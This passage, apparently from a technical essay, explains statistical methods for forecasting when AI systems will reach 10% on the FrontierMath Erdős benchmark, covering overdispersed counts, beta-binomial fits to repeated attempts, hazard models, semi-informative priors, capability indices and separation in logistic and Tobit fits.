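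Differences between problems, by contrast, reduce the variance of the total. If each conjecture has its own fixed chance pᵢ of being solved, and the outcomes are independent, the variance of the number solved is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is never more than the binomial variance for the same average chance. For example, a system that always solves two conjectures and never solves the other 66 would score 2.9% every time. Adding extra variance is therefore the right correction for differences between systems or periods, but not for differences in difficulty within one run.

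The wider record of Erdős problems shows how strong the clustering over time can be. *Erdős problems in the AI era*, a website that tracks the main catalogue, lists how many existing entries changed to "resolved" each month. From October 2025 to September 2026, the monthly number ranged from 3 to 28, with a mean of 14.25 and a variance of about 84, almost six times the mean. A Poisson distribution with that mean puts 95% of months between 7 and 22, but five of the twelve months fall outside this range. A negative binomial with the same mean and k = 2.9 has a 95% range of 2 to 37, which covers all twelve. The probability of a month with at least 28 changes is 9% under the negative binomial and less than 0.1% under the Poisson.

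Part of this clustering may come from record-keeping, because the dates show when someone updated the catalogue, not when anyone found a proof. The counts also include human solutions. They are still a good reason to avoid Poisson error bars.

### Problems that fall together

The seven conjectures about Sidon sets could cause successes to cluster within a single run. Adamczewski and Bloom say that one new insight might answer all seven, although they would find this very surprising. To see the largest effect this could have, suppose that a system has a 3% chance of solving each conjecture, but solves either all seven of the Sidon conjectures or none of them. The expected number solved is still about two, but the chance of solving at least seven rises from 0.4% to 3.2%, almost entirely because of the 3% chance that the system solves all the Sidon conjectures.

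Three other conjectures are mutually exclusive. They concern the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each value. Proving any one would disprove the other two, and disproofs count, so a single proof could resolve all three. That would be worth 4.4%, more than GPT-6 Astra's whole launch score. A proof that the answer is not 5 would resolve only one. In an official run the system attempts each conjecture separately, so it would presumably have to prove the exact value three times to get full credit.

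A forecaster can handle both cases by simulating clusters of problems instead of single problems. The probabilities within a cluster will be guesses, but so is the assumption that 68 conjectures are independent, and that assumption makes large jumps look much too unlikely.

### What repeated attempts show

We can use Epoch AI's extra attempts with GPT-6 Astra to check whether one success rate fits all the conjectures. The costs below are at the system's actual prices.

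| Conjecture | Resolved | Completed attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 | 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 | 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 | 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 | 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 | 172 | – |

The overall success rate is 7.3% (14 of 192 attempts). If every attempt had that chance of success, about 13 conjectures would have had at least one success, but only five did. The chance of six successes in six attempts at a given conjecture would be about 1 in 7 million.

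A beta-binomial model, which draws a separate p for each conjecture, makes the data several billion times more likely than a single rate does. The best-fitting parameters are roughly a = 0.023 and b = 0.38. This fit assumes three or four attempts at each of the 56 unsolved conjectures, because the record gives only the total number of attempts at them. In the fitted distribution, p is close to 0% for most conjectures and close to 100% for a few, and the correlation between two attempts at the same conjecture is 0.71.

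After some attempts at a conjecture, the model's chance of success on the next one is

(a + successes) / (a + b + attempts)

The estimated chance that the next attempt at a conjecture succeeds is 0.7% after three failures, 30% after one success in three attempts, and 73% after a single successful attempt. One more attempt at each of the 56 unsolved conjectures should therefore produce about 0.4 successes in total, while the single-rate model predicts four.

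The two models also give different chances that GPT-6 Astra would score zero if it took the official test again. A single rate of 2.9% gives a 13% chance. The beta-binomial gives about 0.5%, because the system resolved conjectures 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, each time for less than $300. The usual standard error of 2 percentage points roughly measures how much the score would vary on a fresh set of similar problems, but it greatly exaggerates how much the score would change on the same 68.

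These fitted values are rough because Epoch AI varied the budgets and set-ups, tried some conjectures more times than others, and didn't count attempts that infrastructure failures cut short. The rates also apply only to GPT-6 Astra. Other solvers later resolved at least five of the 56 conjectures, but that isn't evidence that GPT-6 Astra would have resolved them with a few more tries.

### "Solved at least once" as an early signal

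A benchmark score is the number of problems a system solves in one run. A forecaster can also count the problems solved at least once in many runs. If the system solves problem i with probability pᵢ in each run, the expected share of problems solved at least once in k runs is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k over all problems.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) measured the share of FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 problems that GPT-5 solved at least once. One run solved 29% of the problems, and 32 runs together solved 46%. With a 29% chance of solving each problem in every run, five runs would have solved 82%. The gain from doubling the number of runs fell from 5.4 percentage points (one run to two) to 1.5 (16 runs to 32).

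This could serve as an early signal because if a system finds the right idea once, its successor may find it every time. The overlap in which problems different systems solve gives this argument some support. Epoch AI sorted its runs of various models into six groups, and 140 of the 165 problems solved by any model were solved in at least two groups. The main exception was ChatGPT Agent, the only system with web search, which solved 14 problems that no other group solved.

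The signal's upper limit is easy to misread because faulty problems can go unsolved however capable the model is. Epoch AI sampled ten problems that no run had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each, and it solved none. Many of the ten were probably among the faulty problems that Epoch AI found later.

On FrontierMath Erdős, the official count at launch was two of 68 conjectures, but five had been solved at least once. A system that was only cheaper and more reliable than GPT-6 Astra could therefore score 7.4% without solving anything new. Reaching 10% takes seven conjectures, including at least two from outside the original five. That step looked much smaller by 29 October, when various solvers had together solved 17 of the 68.

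However, the count depends heavily on effort and can never go down. A problem with a 1% chance of being solved per attempt has a 63% chance of being solved at least once in 100 attempts. Epoch AI's five solutions took more than ten times as much computation as the official run, which cost about $20,000. Forecasters can treat a rise in the count as evidence of better systems only if they also know how much effort increased.

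### From a hazard to a date

A count model gives the expected number of successes in a period. The hazard, h(t), is a more natural starting point for forecasting the date of a milestone. It is the rate at which the milestone is reached at time t, given that it has not been reached before.

Divide the time from now to some date T into short steps of length Δ. The chance of getting through one step without the milestone is 1 − h(t)·Δ. Getting to T without it means getting through every step, so we multiply these chances together. As the steps get shorter, the product approaches exp(−H(T)), where H(T) is the total hazard added up from now to T. This gives

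P(milestone by T) = 1 − exp(−H(T))

With a constant hazard of 0.1 a month, the probability is 45% within six months and 70% within a year.

Benchmark milestones don't arrive continuously, because a score can change only when somebody tests a system. It is often easier to give each future test j its own chance qⱼ of reaching the milestone, provided no earlier test has done so:

P(milestone within J tests) = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_J)

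If the chances of success on four successive tests are 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%, the chance of at least one success is 27%. If they stay at 2%, it is 8%. A forecaster can't tell from four zeros which of these patterns is closer to the truth, so the forecast depends mostly on the assumed trend in the hazard.

Time to first success can be measured in dollars spent on an attempt instead of calendar time. An attempt that runs out of money is then censored, since we know only that success would have cost more than the limit. The four proofs of conjecture 126 cost $154, $194, $247 and $249. A constant hazard per dollar fitted to these costs would put about half of all proofs below $154, so the probability that none of the four would fall below that amount is about 5%. Four proofs are weak evidence, but a hazard that rises with spending makes sense here because any proof in Lean takes some minimum amount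 of work.

### When the success came between two tests

The date on which a milestone first shows up in the record is usually later than the date on which it became possible. If the last failed test was at time t₁ and the first successful one was at t₂, the milestone's contribution to the likelihood is

exp(−H(t₁)) − exp(−H(t₂))

which is the probability of reaching it somewhere between the two tests. A milestone that nobody has reached by the data cutoff C contributes exp(−H(C)).

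Suppose a test fails at month 3 and another succeeds at month 6. Treating month 6 as the exact date gives a best estimate of one event per six months, or 0.17 a month. The interval formula gives 0.23, so the shortcut underestimates the hazard by about 28%. This correction assumes that the milestone stays reached once a system can reach it, and that the tests would detect it. It does not apply if the target is the publication date, which is known exactly.

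FrontierMath Erdős contains only conjectures that were open in August 2026, so any that AI had already solved were excluded. Counting the months before August as failures would therefore bias the hazard downwards. The earlier successes are still informative about this kind of problem, but evidence of them has to come from outside the benchmark, such as Bloom's estimate that AI had already solved three to five problems of similar calibre.

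### Events that have never happened

If a milestone has never occurred, the success rate that best fits the record is zero, which is useless as a forecast. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a small positive probability instead. It starts by assuming that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the chance of success on the next trial is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

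After n trials with no successes, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of success on the next trial and an m/(n + m + 1) chance of at least one success in the next m trials. The rule is equivalent to adding one success and one failure to the record and using the resulting success rate as the probability for the next trial.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. If each year since 1956 counts as a failed trial, there were 64 failures by 2020, and the rule gives AGI a 1 in 66 chance of arriving the following year and a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. But *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (Epoch AI, 2022) points out that the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given AGI a 50% chance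 of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years.

Davidson's remedy is to let the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial, f, and a number of "virtual successes", v, that controls how quickly failures change it. After n failures, the chance on the next trial is

v / (v/f + n)

Laplace's rule is the case where the starting chance of success, f, is 1/2 and the number of virtual successes, v, is 1. If f is 1/100, then 100 failures lower the chance of success on the next trial to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten. The forecaster also has to choose when to start counting and what counts as a trial. Davidson calls the result a semi-informative prior because it uses rough comparisons with other technologies but no evidence about how close the goal is.

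With calendar years as trials and f = 1/300, Davidson's probability of AGI by 2036 is 4%. It is 8% if a trial is a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, and 15% if a trial is a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system. These probabilities are higher because both inputs are growing, so the coming years contain many more trials. Davidson's overall estimate, made in 2021, was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

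The starting assumption matters even more on a new benchmark, because there are few failures to correct it. None of the five systems in the FrontierMath Erdős launch table reached 10%. If we start with one virtual success and count each tested system as a trial, we get the following forecasts.

| Chance assumed for the first system | Chance for the next system | Chance that at least one of the next six succeeds |
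|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 14% | 50% |
| 1/20 | 4% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 1% | 5% |

The choice of what counts as a trial can change the answer just as much. GPT-6 Astra's 172 failed attempts were spread over 56 conjectures, or about three per conjecture. If we apply Laplace's rule to each conjecture separately, the chance of success on the next attempt is roughly 1 in 5, so another round should resolve about 11 of them. If we pool all the attempts, the chance is 1/174 and the expected number is 0.3. Treating each conjecture separately ignores evidence about difficulty from the other 55, while pooling assumes that they are all equally hard. The beta-binomial fit, which uses data from all 61 conjectures but lets their difficulty vary, gave 0.4.

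Davidson argues that the framework doesn't depend on AI research literally being a series of independent trials, because the forecaster can judge the resulting distribution of dates directly. That seems right, but it means a semi-informative prior for a benchmark milestone mostly reflects the forecaster's starting opinion. It is mainly useful for checking how far a few failures should shift that opinion, which is usually not very far.

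### A test of the constant rate

Events since the launch of FrontierMath Erdős provide a real test. Five conjectures had been solved at the launch, and Epoch AI's web page listed 17 as solved on 29 October, 58 days later.

Whether a Poisson model would have predicted this depends on which earlier period we take the rate from. If all of Bloom's three to five earlier solutions came in the first eight months of 2026, the rate was about one every two months, and the probability of 12 more in 58 days was less than 1 in 100 million. If we use August alone, when Epoch AI was running its own attempts, the rate was five a month. We would then expect about nine solutions in 58 days, and the probability of 12 or more was 23%. The rate evidently wasn't constant. It jumped when a better system arrived and someone spent a lot of money on these particular problems.

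Even the August rate doesn't predict when the solutions came out. Many of the new ones came out together on 6 October, in OpenAI's release of more than 700 papers. The web page doesn't give the number, but if it was only five, the August rate of 0.16 a day implies a chance of about 1 in 20,000 that at least one of the 58 days would have five or more solutions.

A compound Poisson model handles this better. It assumes that batches arrive at random and that each batch contains a random number of solutions. As an illustration, suppose that ten of the 12 came in one release and the other two came singly. There were then three arrivals, not 12. Here are the forecasts for another 58 days if the same pattern continued:

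| | Ordinary Poisson | Compound Poisson |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of solutions | 12 | 12 |
| Standard deviation | 3.5 | 10 |
| Chance of no solutions | under 0.001% | 5% |

Both models have the same mean, but the ordinary Poisson treats one large release as ten separate pieces of evidence for a high rate, so a forecaster who used it would be far too confident that solutions would keep coming. Neither column reflects that only 51 conjectures remain, or that these are probably harder than the ones already solved.

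The contents of a batch are also hard to count. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the papers form 372 families, which can include alternative proofs and consequences of the main result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 problems fully solved, and that 42% have a complete proof in Lean. The batch's 9% success rate therefore falls to 6% if only full solutions count, and to 4% if only results with a Lean proof count. The paper also reports a 45% rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement, so a rate from one batch doesn't apply to the next.

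Records can lag well behind such a batch. On 17 October, *Erdős problems in the AI era* still showed no changes for the month, 11 days after the release. October would have looked unusually quiet in a model fitted to the catalogue's dates that day.

Another burst followed in late November, when volunteers set their own AI agents to work on open problems through a website called Left to Solve. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*, the site launched on 26 November and reported 2,616 solutions by the following Monday. Many were for conjectures about integer sequences, and the site flags some proofs as repeats of known results or as answers to wrongly stated problems. No hazard rate fitted to earlier solutions could have predicted this burst, because it began when a student built a website.

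The October batch matters for the 10% milestone on FrontierMath Erdős mainly because the model that produced it might do well in an official run. The solutions themselves don't count towards an official score because they were produced outside one. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company is working to release the model responsibly, but gives no date. A sensible forecast would therefore assign a block of probability to the milestone being reached in that run, instead of spreading all the probability evenly over time.

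Suppose the model has a 60% chance of an official test within six months, and a 70% chance of resolving at least seven conjectures if tested. It then has a 42% chance of reaching the milestone in that time. All other systems, with a combined hazard of 0.02 a month, have an 11% chance over the same period. If the two are independent, the chance of the milestone within six months is 1 − 0.58 × 0.89, or about 48%. The 70% is the hardest number to justify. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computation behind OpenAI's average result cost $100 to $1,000, and an official run would also have to produce the Lean proof, all for no more than $300.

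## Using denser benchmarks to inform a sparse one

A handful of successes is too few to establish a trend, whichever model the forecaster fits. The main solution is to use other benchmarks, where the systems that scored zero on FrontierMath Erdős have many non-zero scores. A forecaster can use those scores to estimate each system's general capability, and then estimate how capability relates to success on the sparse benchmark.

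### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index does the first half of this job. In the method behind it, Ho and colleagues give each system m a capability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The expected score is

score(m, b) = logistic(α_b·(C_m − D_b)), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A system is expected to score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The benchmark's slope controls how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, the same increase takes about 35.

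The fit estimates every capability, difficulty and slope at once from the scores alone, without release dates or training computation. Two benchmarks can be compared even if no system has been tested on both, as long as a third benchmark shares systems with each of them. The scale is arbitrary because adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

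Ho and colleagues found that the best systems improved by 0.55 units a year on their original scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. However, a single straight line may not summarize the trend well. When they allowed the slope to change once, the best fit put the change in April 2024, with the yearly gain rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units.

Epoch AI later repeated the analysis on the index itself, with systems released up to December 2025. It again found that growth sped up in April 2024, from 8.3 to 15.5 index points a year. This estimate is based on only 17 record-setting systems, and the 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times. Ho and colleagues' method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. Still, growth has continued at about the faster rate so far. Gemini 3 Pro was rated 154 in November 2025 and GPT-6 Astra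 was rated 166 about ten months later, which is close to 15 points a year, although Epoch AI changed its fitting method in between.

### Estimating difficulty from zeros

A benchmark on which every system scores zero must be hard, but the fit can't determine how hard. The two systems with published ratings that scored zero on FrontierMath Erdős are GPT-5.6 Sol (rated 162) and Claude Fable 5.1 (rated 164). The table assumes that the slope is 0.15 (an invented value) and that each system is equally likely to solve each of the 68 conjectures, with the probability given by the formula above. The middle column gives the chance that both systems score zero. The last column adds GPT-6 Astra's score of 2 out of 68 and compares each difficulty with the best-fitting one.

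| Difficulty | Chance of the two zeros | Likelihood with GPT-6 Astra's score, relative to the best |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 190 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 195 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 210 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 220 | 0.97 | 0.004 |

With only the zeros, the likelihood keeps rising as the difficulty grows, so a difficulty of 1,000 fits slightly better than one of 220. The zeros rule out difficulties below about 188 at the 5% level but set no upper limit. Adding GPT-6 Astra's two successes makes very high difficulties implausible and gives a best estimate of 195, with a 95% interval from about 187 to 207.

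Fitting software can hide the missing upper limit on a benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI's current method models scores with a beta distribution, which can't produce an exact zero, so it enters zeros as 0.1%. At a typical noise level (a standard deviation of 10 percentage points for a system expected to score 50%), a single score of 0.1% fits best when the expected score is about 1.2%, so a benchmark with only zeros would get a finite difficulty. Entering the zeros as 0.01% instead would lower the best-fitting expected score to about 0.7% and make the benchmark look harder, even though the actual results were the same.

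The result depends heavily on the slope, which one success doesn't determine, so the next table repeats the calculation with slopes borrowed from other benchmarks. The steepest slope comes from two results that Epoch AI lists for an early version of FrontierMath, where GPT-5 nano (rated 138.8) scored 8% and GPT-5 mini (rated 142.0) scored 19%.

| Slope | Source of the slope | Lowest difficulty from the two zeros | Best estimate with the success | Rating for an expected score of 10% |
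|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | WeirdML | 211 | 222 | 194 |
| 0.15 | Invented | 188 | 195 | 180 |
| 0.21 | ARC-AGI | 181 | 186 | 176 |
| 0.31 | Early FrontierMath, two systems | 175 | 179 | 172 |

All four curves pass close to the launch results, but they put the 10% level from 6 to 28 points above GPT-6 Astra. The early FrontierMath slope has the advantage of coming from mathematics, but it is based on two small systems from one developer and on problems with known answers.

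### Forecasting in two steps

A capability rating becomes a forecast when the forecaster adds a trend over time. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, split the problem into two regressions:

rating = c·(release date) + d

score = logistic(e·rating + f)

They fit the straight line only to frontier systems, meaning those that no earlier system had beaten. They fit the S-shaped curve to all systems, assuming that a given rating implies the same score whether or not the system is at the frontier. The date step can therefore use systems that were never tested on the target benchmark, and the score step can use weaker systems that don't show how fast the frontier is advancing.

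Pimpale and colleagues tried two ratings, the first principal component of a table of benchmark scores and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena. The principal component is the weighted sum of scores that varies most between systems, and it stops rising once systems max out its benchmarks. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two systems and pick the better one. Its Elo ratings have no such ceiling, but they have meaning only relative to the other systems in the pool. When testing the principal component, the researchers left the target benchmark out of it, because otherwise they would partly be predicting a score from itself. In their tests on past data, discussed in a later section, the best two-step versions beat direct extrapolation from release dates.

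The same precaution applies to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI includes both versions of FrontierMath Tier 4 in the index, so a forecaster predicting Tier 4 should refit the index without either version. FrontierMath Erdős isn't in the index, so its scores can't leak into the ratings that way.

Elicitation also has to match in both steps, because combining a rating from one kind of set-up with a score from the other would give a curve that fits neither. Pimpale and colleagues got a score of about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple set-up, while the best public set-up for the same system reached 62%, so they made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation.

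On a sparse benchmark, nearly all the uncertainty is in the score step. The lowest and highest targets in the last table, 172 and 194, differ only in the assumed slope. At 15.5 index points a year, the frontier would take about 5 months to rise from 166 to 172, but 22 months to reach 194. By comparison, if the target is 180, raising the growth rate from 13 to 18 points a year (Epoch AI's 90% interval) shortens the wait only from 13 months to 9.

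### Working problem by problem

Item response models apply the same idea to single problems. Psychologists developed them to compare students who had taken different exams. In the common two-parameter version, the chance that a system with ability θ solves problem i is

P(correct) = logistic(aᵢ·θ − bᵢ)

where bᵢ reflects the problem's difficulty and aᵢ is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the problem separates strong systems from weak ones. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) fits this model to AI agents' answers, with separate abilities for knowledge and reasoning. It places a prior on each problem's parameters, log aᵢ ~ N(0, 0.5) and bᵢ ~ N(0, 2), which keeps the estimates finite for a problem that every system gets wrong. For such a problem, the prior sets the upper end of the difficulty estimate.

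A problem-level fit helps explain where a benchmark's slope comes from. Suppose that 68 problems all have a = 1, with 4 at b = 2, 24 at b = 4 and 40 at b = 6. A system with ability 0 solves one on average, and raising its ability to 2 brings the expected number to 5.6. If all 68 problems were equally hard, with the same starting average, the expected number would rise to 6.8. A spread of difficulties flattens the benchmark's curve, so a forecaster who borrows a slope from a denser benchmark also assumes that the sparse one has a similar mix of easy and hard problems.

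GPT-6 Astra's repeated attempts show that the Erdős conjectures differ greatly in difficulty for that system, but not how many index points separate an easy conjecture from a hard one. To estimate that gap, other systems with different ratings would have to attempt the same conjectures and sometimes succeed.

A forecaster could also estimate a problem's difficulty from data other than AI results. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) fits a two-parameter item response model to AI results and ties the difficulty scale to how long people take to complete the tasks. In principle, a forecaster could use a problem's human completion time to place it on that scale before any system had solved it. But the Erdős conjectures were open when Epoch AI chose them, so they had no human completion times.

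Ho and colleagues chose benchmark averages because results for single problems are often unavailable. With averages, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its problems' weight in the fit, even though the underlying answers are the same.

### A capability index in a Tobit or hurdle equation

With the index in place of the release date, the latent average in a Tobit model becomes

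m = a + b·C

where C is the system's rating. In a hurdle model, C can enter both the equation for scoring above zero and the one for the size of the score. The size equation has the most to gain, because one or two successes can't show how sizes grow. The forecaster can instead borrow a slope from a denser benchmark, at the cost of the assumption tested in the last table.

Ratings are estimates, though, and their errors aren't small compared with the differences that matter here. In Epoch AI's data to December 2025, GPT-5.2 had a rating of 152.0 with a 90% interval from 149.0 to 157.0, or a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. The three rated systems in the Erdős launch table are all within 2 points of each other.

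Treating noisy ratings as exact flattens the fitted slope. If the true ratings have variance V and the errors have variance E, the slope shrinks on average to V/(V + E) of its true value. With standard deviations of 4 points for the true ratings and 2 for the errors, it falls by a fifth. The flattened slope is acceptable for predicting a system's score from a published rating with the same sort of error, but it is too low for predicting what happens when the whole frontier moves up by 15 points.

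The final probability also has to account for error in the predicted rating. Suppose that scores rise by 1 percentage point per index point, the latent average at a future system's predicted rating is 0%, and σ is 4 points after removing rating errors. The chance of a score of at least 10% is then 0.6%. If the predicted rating has a standard deviation of 3 points, the total spread becomes √(16 + 9) = 5 points, and the chance rises to 2.3%, almost four times as high.

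The treatment of this error can make a large difference even with far more data. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) regresses posted AI prices on a capability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. The estimated yearly fall in log price at constant capability ranges from 0.34 to 0.89 across three treatments of the error and two sets of linking benchmarks.

One method draws random "plausible values" of each system's capability and reruns the regression with them. Because the draws used benchmark scores but not prices, they reduced the estimated effect of capability to 0.61 of its value. Drawing ratings without the sparse benchmark's results would flatten a forecaster's slope in the same way. Fitting the dense and sparse benchmarks together is better because each draw then takes all the scores into account.

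Zhu also removed six linking benchmarks that showed signs of contamination (their answers may have leaked into training data). The ranking of systems hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but under one treatment the yearly fall in price was 0.40 smaller. Milestone forecasts can have the same problem because they depend on the distances between systems on the scale as well as their order.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* offers a template for carrying error in the ratings into the forecast. It typically takes 1,000 random draws of the benchmark parameters from the main fit, resamples each system's scores ten times per draw, and re-estimates the ratings each time. A forecaster could fit the Tobit or hurdle equation to each set of ratings, calculate the milestone probability from each fit, and average the probabilities. The ratings in a set should stay together because their errors are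 correlated, and drawing each one separately from its published interval would lose that correlation.

### Whether a hard benchmark needs a different ability

This method assumes that the dense benchmarks measure the same ability the sparse benchmark requires. That assumption could easily be wrong, because proving an open conjecture may require originality or the ability to sustain a very long argument in Lean, and ordinary exam questions measure neither. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised system can get a low rating despite being very capable in its own field, so a system built only for theorem proving could reach the milestone with a rating well below the one expected.

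The main reply is that benchmark scores are strongly correlated. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compares 96 system configurations on twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks is positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and by a standard statistical rule, the scores share only one common factor. Ho and colleagues' single number explains an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

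But some of that correlation exists because newer systems tend to be better at everything. In Zhu's data, the main factor accounts for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks share. Release date explains about half the variation in that factor, and adjusting for it lowers the factor's share by 14.9 percentage points. Zhu also tried to predict each benchmark from the other eleven. Several factors did better than one with the linear methods that predicted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. The gain was modest, with squared error on the four benchmarks of economically useful work falling by 0.037 on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1.

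The number of abilities that researchers find also varies with their methods. Zhu describes one study that found three factors in 27 tasks and another that found eight in 44 benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) separates model size from several distinct capabilities, and reports better predictions for unfamiliar systems than methods based on scaling laws. So one number summarizes the dense benchmarks well, but probably not completely.

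Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* bears more directly on hard mathematics. Its main component accounts for about half the variation in scores. FrontierMath Tier 4 has the lowest weight of the twelve benchmarks listed for that component, perhaps partly because so many systems scored near zero on it at the time. A smaller component, barely distinguishable from noise, separates Claude models, which were strong at agentic tasks, from systems that were better at vision and advanced mathematics.

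The article gives two possible explanations for the correlation between benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives every score. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but developers work on all of them at once. Both would produce much the same table of scores, but they have different implications for a forecast, because in the contingent world progress on a hard benchmark depends on whether developers choose to work on that kind of problem.

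Later scores fit the contingent explanation fairly well. By 2026, Claude Fable 5 was ahead of GPT-5.5 on Tier 4, so the earlier weakness in mathematics was not permanent. Mathematics also stands out in the work of Zhang and colleagues, where the best scores attainable with a given amount of training computation kept rising for mathematical reasoning but were fairly stable over time for four of the six benchmarks. A forecaster who had used older systems to estimate how mathematics scores depend on computation would have underestimated newer systems' scores.

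A mathematics index is a reasonable compromise. Epoch AI calculates one by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the main fit and re-estimating the systems' ratings from mathematics benchmarks alone. The index can show which systems are unusually strong in mathematics, but it can't be used to estimate a growth rate specific to the subject, because Epoch AI scales all its subject indices to rise at the same overall pace as its general index.

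The forecaster can also account for the objection in the model by adding a random term to each system's rating for ability specific to the sparse benchmark. In the illustration with a slope of 0.15, an expected score of 10% requires a rating of about 180. If the specific ability has a standard deviation of 4 index points, a system rated 170 has a 0.5% chance of reaching that expected score. If the standard deviation is 8 points, the chance is 10%. The forecaster can't tell from the launch results which standard deviation is right, and so has to estimate it from denser benchmarks, by checking how far systems' scores on each one differ from the scores predicted by their ratings on the others.

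## Fitting with a handful of successes and turning the fit into a date

Forecasters usually estimate their model's parameters by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the recorded scores most probable. With only one or two successes, such values often don't exist. The software may still print an estimate, and a forecast based on it can be far too confident.

### Where maximum likelihood breaks down

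Of the three rated FrontierMath Erdős launch systems, GPT-5.6 Sol (162) and Claude Fable 5.1 (164) scored zero, and GPT-6 Astra (166) scored 2.9%. A Tobit line that rises 2 percentage points per index point can pass exactly through the 2.9% score and lie below zero at the other two ratings. The likelihood of this line is 0.34 if the error standard deviation σ is 1 percentage point, 4.0 if σ is 0.1, and 40 if σ is 0.01. As σ shrinks, the factors for the two zeros approach 1. The factor for the positive score is the peak height of the normal curve, which grows without limit as the curve narrows, so the likelihood has no maximum.

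The same thing happens with any slope above 1.47 points per index point. These lines reach 10% at ratings from just above 166 to 170.8, and as σ goes to zero, each line's rating looks certain.

A second success may not help, because a straight line can pass through any two points. In the earlier invented example of 2 and then 7 conjectures solved a year apart, the line through both scores is below zero at the date of the earlier zero, so σ can still shrink to zero. Maximum likelihood starts to work once the record has a third success off the line, or a zero at a date when the line is positive.

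The first equation of a hurdle model has no σ, but it can fail in another way. Suppose it is a logistic regression on the rating, with even odds of a positive score at 165. The likelihood of the three results is 0.51 with a slope of 1 per index point and 0.99 with a slope of 5, and approaches 1 as the slope goes to infinity. In the limit, every system rated above 165 gets a positive score and none rated below it does. A cut-off at 164.1 or 165.9 would fit just as well.

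This is called separation, meaning that a predictor perfectly splits the zeros from the successes. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) cites a 1984 proof by Adelin Albert and John Anderson that a logistic regression has an infinite estimate exactly when the data are separated. Separation is not strong evidence that the predictor matters. If ratings were unrelated to success, a lone success among n systems would have the highest or lowest rating with probability 2/n, which is 2/3 for these three systems.

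Larger data sets can have the same problem. In *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall*, Rusch, Sablica and Hornik (2026) fit a logistic regression to a survey of 659 people about trips to a Texas lake. Everyone who had paid the lake's annual fee had visited it, but the software gave the fee a coefficient of 16.0 with a standard error of 603 and a p-value of 0.98, so an analyst might drop the fee as irrelevant. Separation can be routine when events are rare. In *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026), ordinary logistic regression was unstable in a large fraction of simulated samples of 100 with three predictors and a success rate of about 1%.

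If the model gives each developer its own level, a developer with only zeros also causes separation. Kosmidis and Firth give the example of a basketball team that had lost all 17 of its games. Its estimated strength was −19 with a standard error of 845, and the software gave no warning.

Tobit models can also have infinite coefficients. *Bias reduction as a remedy to the consequences of infinite estimates* (Köll, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2021) shows that when every row in a group is zero, the group's coefficient goes to minus infinity and the other estimates are the same as if the group had been left out. If a Tobit model had a separate level for Anthropic, Anthropic's two zeros on FrontierMath Erdős would therefore not affect the other estimates.

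A forecaster can spot separation by sorting the rows if there is only one predictor, but needs software if there are several. Rusch and colleagues' R package divoRce, for example, detects separation and identifies the rows and predictors responsible.

### Penalising extreme estimates

David Firth's 1993 method is a common remedy for separation. It maximises

log L + ½·log det(XᵀWX)

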